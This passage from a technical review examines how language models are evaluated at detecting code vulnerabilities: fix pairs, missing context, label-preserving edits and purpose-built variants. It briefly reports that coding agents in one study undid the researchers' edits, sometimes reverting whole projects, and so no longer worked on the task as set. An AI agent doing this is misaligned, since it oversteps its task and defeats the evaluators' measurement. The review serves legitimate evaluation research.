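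The agreement also does not show that the model is using the common text as a shortcut, because missing information could produce the same result. A model that flags everything that looks like a packet parser would show this agreement because it has learned a rule unrelated to the flaw. But a cautious reviewer who reads a function without knowing its callers might object to every unchecked argument, and would show the same agreement. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on these pairs, so their results cannot be used to determine how much of the problem is missing information.

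### When one function does not settle the question

The manual study by Risse and colleagues is the main evidence that information is missing. Besides finding that none of the vulnerable functions contained enough code to establish the flaw, they recorded what else a reader would need:

- **Another function's behaviour**, in 74 cases. A copy may overflow only if a helper function can return a record that is too long.
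- **The arguments that callers pass**, in 64 cases. One function in the Kerberos login system crashes if its argument is a null pointer, but its callers might never pass one.
- **Global variables or macros**, in 8 cases.
- **Type declarations**, in 3 cases. Chromium's `ReadMenu` function multiplies the number of menu items in a message by the size of one item. Whether the result is too large to store depends on the size of an item, which the function's own code does not give.
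- **The system on which the program runs**, in 2 cases.

Risse and colleagues then examined 90 functions that the datasets label harmless and tried to invent a surrounding program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. One of these functions, `HTTP_Clone`, copies fields from one record to another. It is safe in the real program but crashes if a caller passes a null pointer.

Risse and colleagues set a demanding standard by asking whether a reader could judge a function with certainty without seeing any other code. Almost any C function that uses a pointer fails this standard, since C allows a caller to pass a null pointer. Yildiz and colleagues cite a much lower estimate of about 24%, but this is the share of vulnerabilities in real C and C++ projects that arise from several functions working together.

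The objection also affects some pairs more than others. If the flaw depends on an argument, as in `store_name`, a model can treat any argument value as possible. It would then flag the unchecked copy and clear the version with the check, which is the correct answer for the pair, without any information about the callers. Cichoń and Dmitruk also found that the function text contains usable information: simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations ranked most pairs correctly.

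But the same assumption can produce false alarms on repaired code. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* gives the example of `enl_ipc_get`, a function that assembles a message from small pieces. The original version stored the message length in a variable that overflows beyond 64 kilobytes, so the program reserved too little memory and then wrote past the end of it. The patch uses a larger variable. Given only the patched function, GPT-4o flagged the call to `erealloc`, which reserves the memory, because it might fail and return a null pointer. That would be a reasonable concern with C's standard `realloc`, but the project's own `erealloc` ends the program if it fails. The test would count GPT-4o's answer as a false alarm, although a careful human reader who saw only the function could have given the same answer.

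### Supplying code without giving away the answer

Adding context should prevent errors like this one, but context can also reveal the label. Suppose a study shows the unchecked `store_name` with a caller that passes 200 bytes and the repaired version with a caller that passes 20. A model could label both versions correctly by looking only at the callers. Showing the same callers with both versions prevents this.

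Even then, a researcher who already knows about the flaw might pick out the one caller that matters from fifty. This would not reveal which version is flawed, but it would make the flaw much easier to find. A useful control is to show the model the context without the function and ask for a verdict. If the context is the same for both versions, accuracy must be 50%, apart from random variation in the answers. Higher accuracy means the context reveals the label.

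#### CORRECT

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* presents a framework called CORRECT and argues that missing context has made language models look worse than they are. It tests 13 models on 400 of its 2,000 pairs. A function averages about 1,600 tokens, and its context about 13,200. The context contains the functions that the target function calls, the functions those call, and macros, type declarations and global variables. CORRECT merges the context from before and after the fix and gives the model the same merged context with both versions, so the model cannot tell from the context alone which version is vulnerable.

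CORRECT's prompt reveals where to look. CORRECT keeps only the statements that affect the vulnerable ones or depend on them. The prompt describes the kind of weakness, marks the relevant statements with a comment and restricts the analysis to those. It leaves out callers, although the vulnerability depended on callers' arguments in 64 of the vulnerable functions that Risse and colleagues confirmed. Instead, it marks arguments unconnected to the known flaw as irrelevant. Someone searching for an unknown vulnerability would not have these hints. The marks could also reveal the label if they fall in different places in the two versions.

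The scoring is unusual too. GPT-4o judges each explanation against the CVE description and the patch. Flagging the positive variant counts as correct only if the explanation includes the real flaw. Flagging the negative variant counts as a false alarm only if the explanation describes the flaw that the patch removed. If it describes something else, the model gets up to four rounds of feedback telling it to disregard that finding, and the negative variant counts as cleared unless the model then reports the repaired flaw.

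Under these rules, DeepSeek-R1 got 37% of pairs right, with an accuracy of 67% (a net score of 34%). Without context and with ordinary scoring, most of the models had an accuracy between 50% and 55% (a net score of at most 10%). The context, the hints and the scoring all differ between these results, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of context.

The scoring alone could explain much of the gain. Suppose a model reports the overflow in the unchecked `store_name`, then flags the repaired version because `src` might be null. Ordinary scoring counts the pair as both-flagged, while CORRECT would normally count it as correct. This is fairer when the second report identifies another possible flaw, but a developer would still have to investigate it. The 25% expected from coin tosses is also no longer a suitable baseline, because the rules treat the two versions differently.

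CORRECT also examines the explanations for patched functions on which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 disagreed. In 6 of V3's 16 false alarms, the explanation did not mention the patch. For R1, which reasons at length before answering, the explanation left out the patch in only 2 of 21 false alarms. In the other 19, R1 discussed the patch but concluded that it was inadequate, and in 6 of those it had first reached the right conclusion and then changed it. These are small numbers from cases where the models disagreed, but they suggest that a model that flags both versions in a pair has not necessarily overlooked the change.

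#### JitVul's agents

Yildiz and colleagues compared three setups on JitVul: the function alone, the function with the five callers or callees whose text most resembles it, and an agent that chose its own context. The agent could retrieve the names of a function's callers or callees, or the full code of any function, any number of times before giving a verdict. The table shows GPT-4o's pair-correct scores with four prompts.

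| What GPT-4o receives | Basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Worked examples | Reasoning and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 1.0% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 17.6% |
| Function with five callers or callees | 1.0% | 18.7% | 2.4% | 18.8% |
| Agent that looks up code | 17.6% | 19.1% | 18.9% | 18.9% |

With the basic prompt, the agent scores far higher than the model that sees only the function. Most of that advantage disappears when the function-only model is told to reason step by step and given worked examples. The agent's procedure also makes it reason before answering, so the reasoning may explain more of the gain than the extra code does. GPT-4o-mini benefits more from the agent format, with a best score of 20.2% as an agent and 11.8% with the function alone.

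A model may also get a higher pair-correct score only because it gives the two versions different labels more often. Yildiz and colleagues write that reversed pairs typically became more common as pair-correct rose, and that precision was around 50% for all the methods. On balanced pairs, a precision of exactly 50% means the model flags as many repaired functions as vulnerable ones, so its net score is zero. The GPT-4o agent with the basic prompt had an F1 of 57.8%, so if its precision were 52%, its net score would be about 5%. On these figures, the agents may be hardly better than the plain models at telling which version has the flaw.

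One example shows how looking up surrounding code can help an agent. A function in a network capture program opens whatever source a remote user names, and the patch rejects sources that are web addresses. GPT-4o without tools reported the same non-existent buffer overflow in both versions. The agent looked up the function's caller, flagged the original for poor input validation and cleared the patched version, mentioning the new check. Its description of the flaw was vague but much closer to the real problem.

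The context in JitVul can reveal the label because each version of a function comes with a project snapshot from a different time. With the basic prompt, the GPT-4o-mini agent used its tools an average of 5.85 times on vulnerable versions and 1.79 times on repaired ones. Yildiz and colleagues attribute this difference to inconsistent analysis. It could also come from the snapshots, for example if the tools return different amounts of code. Placing both versions of the function in the same snapshot would distinguish between the two explanations.

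The same question applies to a much higher result in their appendix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model with 16 billion parameters, got 69.2% of pairs right when it received callers and callees, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. With the same prompt but only the function, it got 10.9%. Yildiz and colleagues credit the model's specialised training on code, but that training was the same in both conditions. Of three other models given the same addition, one gained about one point and two did worse. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested what appears to be the same model on single functions, and its net score was 0.4%. The 69.2% result needs replication with identical context for both versions before it can count as evidence that callers and callees help this much.

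#### Behavioural contracts

Wang and Huang's *Security Is Relative* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating agents that first writes a behavioural contract, a statement of how the code is supposed to behave. For `store_name`, the contract might require that the function never write more than 64 bytes into `name`, whatever the caller passes. The agents can then check the code against that requirement instead of asking whether it is vulnerable in general.

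Cichoń and Dmitruk report that Wang and Huang's system got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right, while VulTrial, in which four GPT-4o agents argue the case as if in court, got 18.6% of the same number of PrimeVul pairs right. Using several agents therefore doesn't explain the difference by itself. Cichoń and Dmitruk single out 64% as the one result far above the rest, though their review leaves out DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 69.2% on JitVul. Even if Wang and Huang's system reversed every pair it got wrong, its net score would be 28%, higher than that of any of the 68 models Cichoń and Dmitruk tested.

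The meaning of the 64% depends on what the system reads when it writes the contract. If it uses documentation and other code that existed before the fix, and applies one contract to both versions, the contract cannot reveal the label. If it reads the patch or the CVE description, the contract may restate the answer. Writing a separate contract for each version carries another risk. An agent that reads only the unchecked `store_name` might conclude that callers must limit `len`, and the flawed code would then satisfy its contract.

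### Agents that find vulnerabilities in whole projects

AI agents have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, even though models score so low on fix pairs. The agents have a different task and more ways to correct their mistakes. They can read any file in a project, and many can also compile and run the program.

Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed. On a first reading, an agent flags 9 of the flawed functions and half of the others, about 5,000 suspects in all. It then tries to construct an input that crashes the program for each suspect, and succeeds for 6 of the 9 real flaws. It reports only those six, so the people who read its reports never see the 4,995 false alarms. If the same first reading also flagged the repaired versions of 9 of the 10 flawed functions, the model's net score on those pairs would be zero.

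A count of confirmed discoveries shows that a whole system, including its tools and tests, can find real flaws, but not how many it missed or how many false alarms the tests removed. A fix-pair score measures a single judgement that the model makes about a fixed piece of text without being able to test it. A model can therefore do poorly on pairs and still be useful inside an agent, and an agent's discoveries are weak evidence of whether the same model's unaided verdict on a function is reliable.

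Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by running an agent on a project before and after a fix. The agent would get the pair right if it reported the flaw in the earlier version and not in the later one. For memory errors, an agent that must produce a crash would have a large advantage, because the input that crashed the earlier version should not crash the later one. A missing permission check would be a harder test, since the program runs normally with or without the check.

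## Edits that should not change the answer

Label-preserving edits test whether a model's answer stays the same when the flaw remains, while fix pairs test whether it changes when the flaw is removed. But a changed answer after a label-preserving edit has several possible causes besides a shortcut, and some published edits alter the program they are supposed to preserve.

### What each kind of edit tests

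*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collected 94 such edits from 28 publications, 25 of which renamed variables. Most of the edits in use fall into five families.

| Family | Example in `store_name` | Cue it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `name` becomes `tmp` | Names that are common in flawed or safe code |
| Comments | Add or delete a remark | Words in comments, or the presence of comments |
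| Layout | Add spaces or line breaks | The formatting habits of a project |
| Unreachable code | Add a block inside `if (0)` | Statements that matter only if they run |
| Equivalent rewrites | `len > 64` becomes `64 < len` | The usual form of a check or loop |

One edit can change several cues. An added comment also makes the function longer, and padding experiments test length separately. For small models with a short input limit, text inserted near the top can push the flaw out of the input.

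### Training on one edit and testing on another

Earlier studies had found that models do worse on edited code, and that training them on code with the same edit restores much of the loss. Risse and Böhme wanted to know what the recovery means. A model trained on functions with added comments may have learned to ignore irrelevant changes, or it may only have become familiar with added comments. Their Algorithm 1 separates the two:

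1. Train a model on the original training data and score it on the original test data. This is the baseline.
2. Apply one edit to every test function and score the same model again.
3. Apply the same edit to every training function, train a new model, and score it on the test set from step 2.
4. Score the new model on test sets made with each of the other edits.
5. Repeat for every edit, then average the changes from the baseline in steps 2, 3 and 4.

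Let *s(k, j)* be the score of a model trained on code with edit *k* and tested on code with edit *j*, where 0 means no edit. The three outputs are averages of *s(0, k) − s(0, 0)*, of *s(k, k) − s(0, 0)*, and of *s(k, j) − s(0, 0)* for all *j ≠ k*.

Risse and Böhme used 11 edits, which gives 110 mismatched combinations for each model. Ten of the edits rename or reorder parameters, rename the function, add or remove comments, add whitespace, add code that never runs, or move code into another function. The eleventh applies one of these ten, chosen at random, to each function. They used Devign and the code samples published with VulDeePecker to test the same six detectors as in their patch experiment.

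| Training and test data | Devign, change in accuracy | VulDeePecker, change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training, edited test | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| Same edit in both | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Different edits | −0.032 | −0.059 |

Training on code edited in the same way as the test code restored 69.0% of the lost accuracy on Devign and 66.2% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker. When the training and test edits differed, the loss was 30.2% larger on Devign and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker than for models trained on unedited code. If training on matching edits had taught the models to disregard irrelevant changes in general, some of the benefit should have carried over to other edits, but on average none did.

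The percentages make the effects sound larger than they are. Devign's test set has 2,732 functions, so a loss of 0.025 is about 68 functions and a loss of 0.032 is about 87. Each percentage is an average of six ratios, one per model, and a ratio can be large when the original loss is tiny. On VulDeePecker, CoTexT's loss more than tripled, but only from 0.006 to 0.020. Dividing the average losses instead gives a further loss of a little over a third, not 77.5%. With mismatched edits, all six models lost more on Devign, but GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa lost slightly less on VulDeePecker.

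Algorithm 1 also lacks a control that tests the retrained models on unedited code, so the further loss could partly come from edited training data making a model worse overall. The failure to recover is better supported than the claim of additional harm.

Training on a mixture of edits did help the models recover part of their lost performance. Risse and Böhme left out one edit, applied a random choice of the others to each training function, and tested on the one they had left out. However, some of the edits are similar, with several adding comments, so the models may have recovered only where the training data contained an edit much like the test edit.

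Whitespace edits changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and deleting comments and renaming identifiers had little more effect. Depending on the model, reordering parameters lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 10.6 points, and adding a call to a new function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1. Copying code from the training set into a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points, which suggests that the models respond to familiar code even where it cannot run.

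A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of its verdicts change. Hort and colleagues counted the changes for VulBERTa and PLBart, using 16 edits on the same Devign test functions. The models changed 49% of their verdicts, about equally in both directions. Two unrelated sets of verdicts would disagree at roughly that rate. This result is hard to reconcile with the small losses that Risse and Böhme measured for the same two models, though a difference in how the two teams prepared the code may explain part of the discrepancy.

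### SecLLMHolmes

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) presents SecLLMHolmes, the best-known early test of general-purpose models. It has 228 short programs and program excerpts in C and Python. Ullah and colleagues wrote 48 by hand as flawed and repaired pairs, took 30 from real projects, and made the remaining 150 by editing the handwritten ones. They tested eight models available in October 2023.

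The seven neutral edits, such as random names, whitespace and unreachable code, produced 84 programs. The six misleading edits, which use names or library calls that wrongly suggest danger or safety, produced another 66. Ullah and colleagues report that such changes led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for Google's PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. The table totals their published counts of answers that were right before an edit and wrong after it.

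| Model and prompt | Neutral edits (of 84) | Misleading edits (of 66) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step instructions | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-4, worked examples | 0 | 10 |
| PaLM 2 (chat), plain question | 0 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 (chat), step-by-step instructions | 6 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 (chat), worked examples | 13 | 19 |
| CodeLlama-34B, plain question | 0 | 17 |
| CodeLlama-34B, worked examples | 11 | 8 |

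The number of correct answers lost to neutral edits depended as much on the prompt as on the model. GPT-4 lost none with two of its prompts and 12 with the third. Some of those 12 losses may be unrelated to the edits, because GPT-4 also changed its answers between identical runs at temperature zero. With one prompt, it flagged the same flawed program in only 4 of 10 runs. The counts don't exclude answers that would have changed on a rerun without any edit, so they are an upper limit on the edits' effect.

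### Results for newer models

These edits still affect vulnerability detectors from 2025. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) rewrote conditions and loops in four equivalent ways, and most of the models it tested did worse, by varying amounts. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on their fine-tuned models with unreachable code, comments, whitespace and line breaks.

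*LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a detector that works on selected slices of a program, and reports that edits to PrimeVul code lowered the detector's precision but raised its recall. This is possible only if the detector flagged more functions after the edits, so the higher recall is not evidence that it recognised more flaws.

In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) set agents a harder task than a yes-or-no verdict. They gave agents a whole project and asked for an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. They tested seven models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, in nine combinations of model and agent software. They used two groups of edits, six standard ones from earlier research and 21 kinds of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) derived from real commits.

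| Code given to the agent | Average success, nine combinations | GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.8% | 63.3% |
| Six standard edits | 26.9% | 45.0% |
| 21 refactorings | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Repeating the runs up to nine times did not close the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, so random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. Task selection is a bigger concern, because Zhu and colleagues used only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. If an agent finds some flaws more easily in the original code and others more easily in the refactored code, this selection favours the first kind, and refactoring will seem to make flaws harder to find in general. Success also fell when Zhu and colleagues applied four of the refactorings in reverse, which fits this account. The results are good evidence that the form of the code affects these agents, but weaker evidence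 that refactored code is inherently harder.

The sample of tasks also seems small. Nearly all the individual success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which would fit ten tasks with three runs each. Zhu and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling combinations of model and software, so the intervals do not include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

Effects on other kinds of code reasoning range from small to very large. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on fixing reported bugs in Python projects, using 54 tasks, four models and two kinds of agent software. Each agent ran 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 edited versions, so both sides of the comparison include variation between runs. The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations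 of model, software and benchmark, and in 6 of them the 95% interval excluded zero. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it.

No model was consistently the most robust. On one benchmark, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with one kind of agent software and 5.2 with the other. Every combination of model and agent software on that benchmark also used more tokens to solve edited tasks, by up to 23%, sometimes without a matching drop in success.

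In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked nine models to predict what short Python functions return. Performance fell by up to 70% after five kinds of edit, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 had some of the largest drops despite near-perfect scores on one of the two original benchmarks. That benchmark dates from 2024 and both models from late 2025, so they may have been trained on it. A model that had memorized the original answers would do worse on the edited versions even if it reasoned about both equally well. Performance fell much less for the agents in the bug-fixing study, perhaps partly because they could run code to check their work.

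### Edits that change the program

The most basic error is an edit that is supposed to preserve a function's behavior but changes it. Hort and colleagues took the code for 39 published edits from four research projects, including Risse and Böhme's, and checked up to 20 edited functions for each. They found that 23 of the 39 edits changed what a function did. One moved the declaration of a loop counter inside a loop, although a later loop still used the counter. If a model changes its answer after such an edit, the new answer may be correct. These errors do not prove that the original studies were wrong, since some edits failed only on code they were not written for.

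Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's printed example of loop unrolling appears to contain an error too. The original function adds up the even numbers in a list. The unrolled version handles the last number separately and adds it even if it is odd, so for the list 1, 2, 3 the original returns 2 and the unrolled version returns 5. The error may only be a misprint, but loop unrolling also caused the largest drops in their study.

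Edits meant to preserve a program's behavior can fail in more ways when applied to whole projects. Mahmud and colleagues give the example of changing `a + b` to `b + a` in Python, which is harmless for numbers but can change the result for text. Programs can also inspect their own variables and methods, so even an unused variable can affect the result. Such cases are rare, but one edited version contains thousands of changes. A rule that fails at one place in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 places.

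Researchers can check an edit in several ways, and each misses something different.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the edited code | Missing declarations and broken syntax | Valid code that behaves differently |
| Compare the compiled programs | Any change to the compiled instructions | Nothing if they are identical, but correct rewrites often compile differently |
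| Run the project's tests | Changes in ordinary behaviour | Inputs that no test covers |
| Replay many generated inputs | Changes in unusual cases | Inputs that the generator never produced |
| Replay a known crash | The accidental removal of the flaw | New flaws, or the same flaw with another input |
| Prove the versions equivalent | Any difference the proof covers | Code too large or complex for the proof tool |

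Comparing compiled programs works well for edits to comments, layout and local variable names, which normally don't affect the compiled instructions. Equivalent rewrites need the later checks. Suppose someone rewrites the safe `store_name` so that it copies only when a condition holds, but types `len <= 65` where the correct limit is 64. The code compiles and will pass any test that does not send exactly 65 bytes, but the negative variant now has an overflow.

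Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 edits wherever it fitted in three projects, and about 43,000 tests gave the same results before and after. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each edited project and ran its tests. They also spent 48 hours generating inputs using the original version, compared the outputs of both versions, and confirmed that the known crash still occurred. Both teams acknowledge that their checks cannot guarantee equivalence. Hort and colleagues call for a shared collection of edits with proofs of correctness.

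Crash tests can mislead in C because an overflow overwrites whatever is next to the buffer in memory, and adding a local variable can change what that is. The edited program may then survive an input that crashed the original, even though the flaw is still there. If the crash no longer occurs, the edit should be inspected before concluding that it removed the flaw.

### Code that no developer would write

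An edit can preserve a program's behavior exactly and still produce code unlike anything in a model's training data. A drop in performance may then come from unfamiliarity, and may not predict how the model will do on ordinary code.

Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, asked ten developers to judge more than 1,000 edits to buggy Java programs. The developers considered 58.8% of the edits natural and 19.3% unnatural. Natural edits accounted for 52.4% of the cases in which an edit disrupted a repair tool. If the 58.8% and 52.4% figures cover the same edits, edits not judged natural disrupted the tools only about 1.3 times as often as natural ones. Unnatural code therefore exaggerated the problem, but natural edits alone still changed the tools' output for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs.

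Naturalness is hard to measure. Le-Cong and colleagues interviewed four senior developers, and three were unsure what the word meant for code. Risse and Böhme used cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each token on average, and found that their edits did not make the code less natural. Le-Cong and colleagues built a measure from the change in cross-entropy and compared it with the developers' judgements. It would rank a natural edit above an unnatural one about 70% of the time, so a good cross-entropy score is only modest evidence that an edit looks normal.

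Agents can also notice an edit and undo it. In the bug-fixing study, one agent looked at the project's history, saw that the latest commit had added the strange code, and undid it. Mahmud and colleagues limited some edits to ten files because agents had often reverted the whole project. An agent that does this is no longer working on the edited version, so its success is little evidence of how it handles edited code.

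### Information that a careful reader would use

Names and comments have no effect when a program runs, but they can carry information. Suppose someone has correctly commented above the unchecked `store_name` that every caller limits `len` to 64. Deleting the comment does not change whether the function is safe, but it removes the only evidence of safety for a reader who sees just this function, so flagging the function becomes reasonable.

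Random variable names also make results hard to interpret. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska show a function that two models could work out, one of them after a correction, until the variable `arr` was renamed `eAJMfVcq`. They also cite evidence that variable names affect how well people understand code, so a drop in performance after this kind of renaming could mean that a model relies on names when it should not, or that it uses them as a person would. Replacing one meaningful name with another, such as `name` with `username`, is a better test of whether the model relies on names when it should not.

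The most direct control is to ask experts to find the flaw in the edited code. If they find it as easily as in the original, the edit has not removed anything they needed. Ullah and colleagues reviewed their edits with this aim, but they did not publish a comparison of how experts did on the original and edited code.

### Models that always give the same answer

Rule A, which always answers "flawed", would pass every test in this family, and a real model can behave much like it. In SecLLMHolmes, none of the 84 neutral edits turned a correct answer from CodeLlama-34B into a wrong one when the model was asked a plain question. But Ullah and colleagues had run the same prompt ten times on one flawed program and its repaired version for each of the two weaknesses behind those edits, and CodeLlama-34B flagged all four programs every time. Its perfect record on the neutral edits is therefore almost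 no evidence that it can find a flaw. After the misleading edits, 17 of its correct answers became wrong, so names did affect its answers.

Less extreme models can have the same problem. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, tested six language models and a fine-tuned UniXcoder and found little correlation between accuracy on unedited code and robustness to edits. Ranking models by stability alone could therefore put a poor detector first.

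Applying each edit to both variants of a pair avoids this problem. A researcher would rename the same variable in the flawed and repaired variants of `store_name`, then count the pair only if the model gets both variants right before and after the renaming. Rule A would score zero on this measure. The test still needs a rerun baseline.

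## Variants written to order, with the cue and the flaw varied separately

A fix pair cannot show whether a model responds to the flaw or to the check that removes it, because the patch changes both. Researchers can separate the two by writing their own variants, including flawed programs that have a check and sound programs that need no check.

### The four-cell design

For `store_name`, this takes two more versions. One has the useless check `if (len > 640) return;` and is still flawed. The other is sound without any check, because its length has a type too small to hold a dangerous value:

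```c
void store_name(const char *src, unsigned char len)
{
    char name[256];
    memcpy(name, src, len);
    save(name, len);
}
```

An `unsigned char` normally holds at most 255, so the copy always fits. Suppose a researcher builds the same four versions of many programs and measures how often a model flags each version. The flag rates below are invented.

| | No check | Check present |
|---|---|---|
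| Flawed | 0.90 | 0.35 (ineffective check) |
| Sound | 0.85 (no check needed) | 0.30 (effective check) |

A fix pair compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one. Their flag rates differ by 0.60, a net score of 60%, which is nearly three times the best result in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test of 68 models. But the other two cells show that the flaw has little effect on the model's answers. Removing the flaw lowers the flag rate by only 0.05 in either column, while adding a check lowers it by 0.55 in either row, whether or not the check works.

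Let *a* and *b* be the flag rates for flawed programs without and with a check, and *c* and *d* the rates for sound programs without and with one. A main effect is the average effect of changing one factor, and the interaction is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other:

- *flaw effect = [(a − c) + (b − d)]/2*
- *cue effect = [(a − b) + (c − d)]/2*
- *interaction = (a − c) − (b − d)*

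The two main effects always add up to *a − d*, the difference measured on the fix pair. In the example they are 0.05 and 0.55, and the interaction is zero. A perfect detector has a flaw effect of 1 and a cue effect of 0, and these values are reversed for Rule B, which calls a function safe if any `if` comes before the copy. Both get a perfect score when tested only on fix pairs.

When the interaction is large, the main effects can mislead. Suppose another model flags flawed programs at a rate of 0.90 and sound ones at 0.85 when there is no check, and at 0.80 and 0.20 when there is one. The flaw then makes a difference of only 0.05 without a check and 0.60 with one. This model distinguishes a good check from a useless one, but it flags most programs that have no check, whether or not they are flawed. Its main effects, about 0.33 and 0.38, describe neither situation, so a study should publish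 all four rates. With equally noisy cells, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so measuring an interaction as precisely takes four times as many base programs.

The example is not perfectly controlled. Removing the flaw changes the type and the buffer size in the versions without a check, but only the limit in the versions with one. A stricter set would use `unsigned char len` in all four versions and vary only the buffer size (64 or 256) and the presence of `if (len > 200) return;`. The buffer size alone would then determine whether the function is flawed. The drawback is that the check would be unnecessary in the sound version.

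### Putting the cue outside the code

Some studies avoid the problem by changing only the text around the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) adds context to the prompt that is meant to trigger a mental shortcut known from human psychology. A model counts as susceptible if it flags the same code at different rates in two contexts. Editing the prompt cannot accidentally add or remove the flaw, so any systematic difference must come from the context. But the measure averages over all the code, so it gives only the cue effect, and opposite changes on different programs can cancel.

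*Trusting the Tool* also varies the flaw. It adds notes like those a static analysis tool might produce, such as "this access is checked", to both versions of each PrimeVul pair. Some notes are true and some are false. A false assurance on the flawed version corresponds to the ineffective check in the table. Comparing its effect with that of a false alarm on the repaired version shows whether models are more easily reassured than alarmed. This design tests how much a model trusts a statement that the code is safe, but the model may react differently to an `if` in the code itself.

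### Ways of making the variants

Writing variants by hand gives the most control but produces few of them. SecLLMHolmes, for example, has only 48 handwritten programs.

The best-known collection of variants produced from templates is the Juliet test suite, which has 61,387 C and C++ functions covering 118 kinds of weakness. Its files contain flawed and sound functions side by side. The labels are reliable, but function and variable names include words such as "good" and "bad", and comments point out the vulnerability, so a model can label the functions correctly without analysing what they do.

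Program mutation starts from existing code and applies small automatic changes. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) describe seven kinds of edit, each with a version that preserves the program's behaviour and one that breaks it. For example, one edit reverses the condition of an `if`. The preserving version also swaps the two branches, while the breaking version leaves them where they are. They discard a preserving edit if the edited program fails any test, and a breaking edit if the edited program passes them all.

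Language models can make less mechanical changes. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) use them to rewrite film reviews, news articles and sentence pairs, sometimes reversing the label and sometimes keeping it. In one variant of their method, the model first lists the words responsible for the label and then changes as few of them as possible. This step is risky for code. If the generator wrongly treats any check as enough to make a copy safe, it will add or remove checks, and the variants will reproduce the shortcut they were supposed to expose.

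### SV-TrustEval-C

Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) built the variants in *SV-TrustEval-C* from 377 Juliet files covering 82 kinds of weakness. They first removed cues to the label by deleting comments about the vulnerability, giving functions generic names such as `Sample_func`, and replacing words like "good" and "bad" with neutral ones such as "cat" and "apple". This masking is enough for a model that has never seen the new names. But if one neutral word always replaced "good" and another always replaced "bad", a model fine-tuned on the masked code could learn the new words as easily as the old ones.

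A generator then combines the sound and flawed code with branches. It also adds a third kind of block, called impaired, which avoids the flaw but does not do the function's job. The branch conditions decide which block runs, so a variant can look flawed but be safe because its flawed code never executes. The generator produced 1,297 unsafe variants and 1,286 safe ones, all of which compile.

Li, Branco and colleagues tested eleven models. They first asked whether the original Juliet functions were vulnerable, then about the variants, for which the possible answers were safe, impaired, unsafe and unknown. The last column gives the results for prompts that included worked examples.

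| Model | Flawed Juliet functions flagged | Sound Juliet functions cleared | Variants, accuracy | Variants, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 56.7% | 76.4% | 41.6% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 87.0% | 24.1% | 45.2% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 66.3% | 36.9% | 38.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 34.6% |

A model that answered "unsafe" to every question about the variants would score 34.6%, since that is the correct answer to 1,297 of the 3,748 questions. When given worked examples, two sizes of CodeLlama got exactly this score overall and identical scores at every level of difficulty, so they almost certainly answered "unsafe" every time.

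The paper concludes that models match patterns instead of reasoning, partly because many of them answer "unsafe" even when the flawed code can never run. These answers do not support that conclusion for CodeLlama, which also flagged every sound Juliet function. A model that always gives the same answer has a cue effect of zero. To show that unreachable flawed code misleads a model, a study would have to compare how often the model flags safe variants with and without such code. The published scores do not separate these two groups.

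The test also gave models little chance to reason. Li, Branco and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, enough to name an option but not to work out which branch runs. They left out OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, because of its cost. The results are therefore evidence about quick judgements by models from 2024 and earlier.

The large models were also less accurate on real code than on Juliet. GPT-4-turbo averaged 49% accuracy on 64 flawed and 64 sound functions from PrimeVul, compared with 67% on Juliet. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 51%, compared with 56% on Juliet. Templates give reliable labels, but they produce short, regular programs that may be easier to judge.

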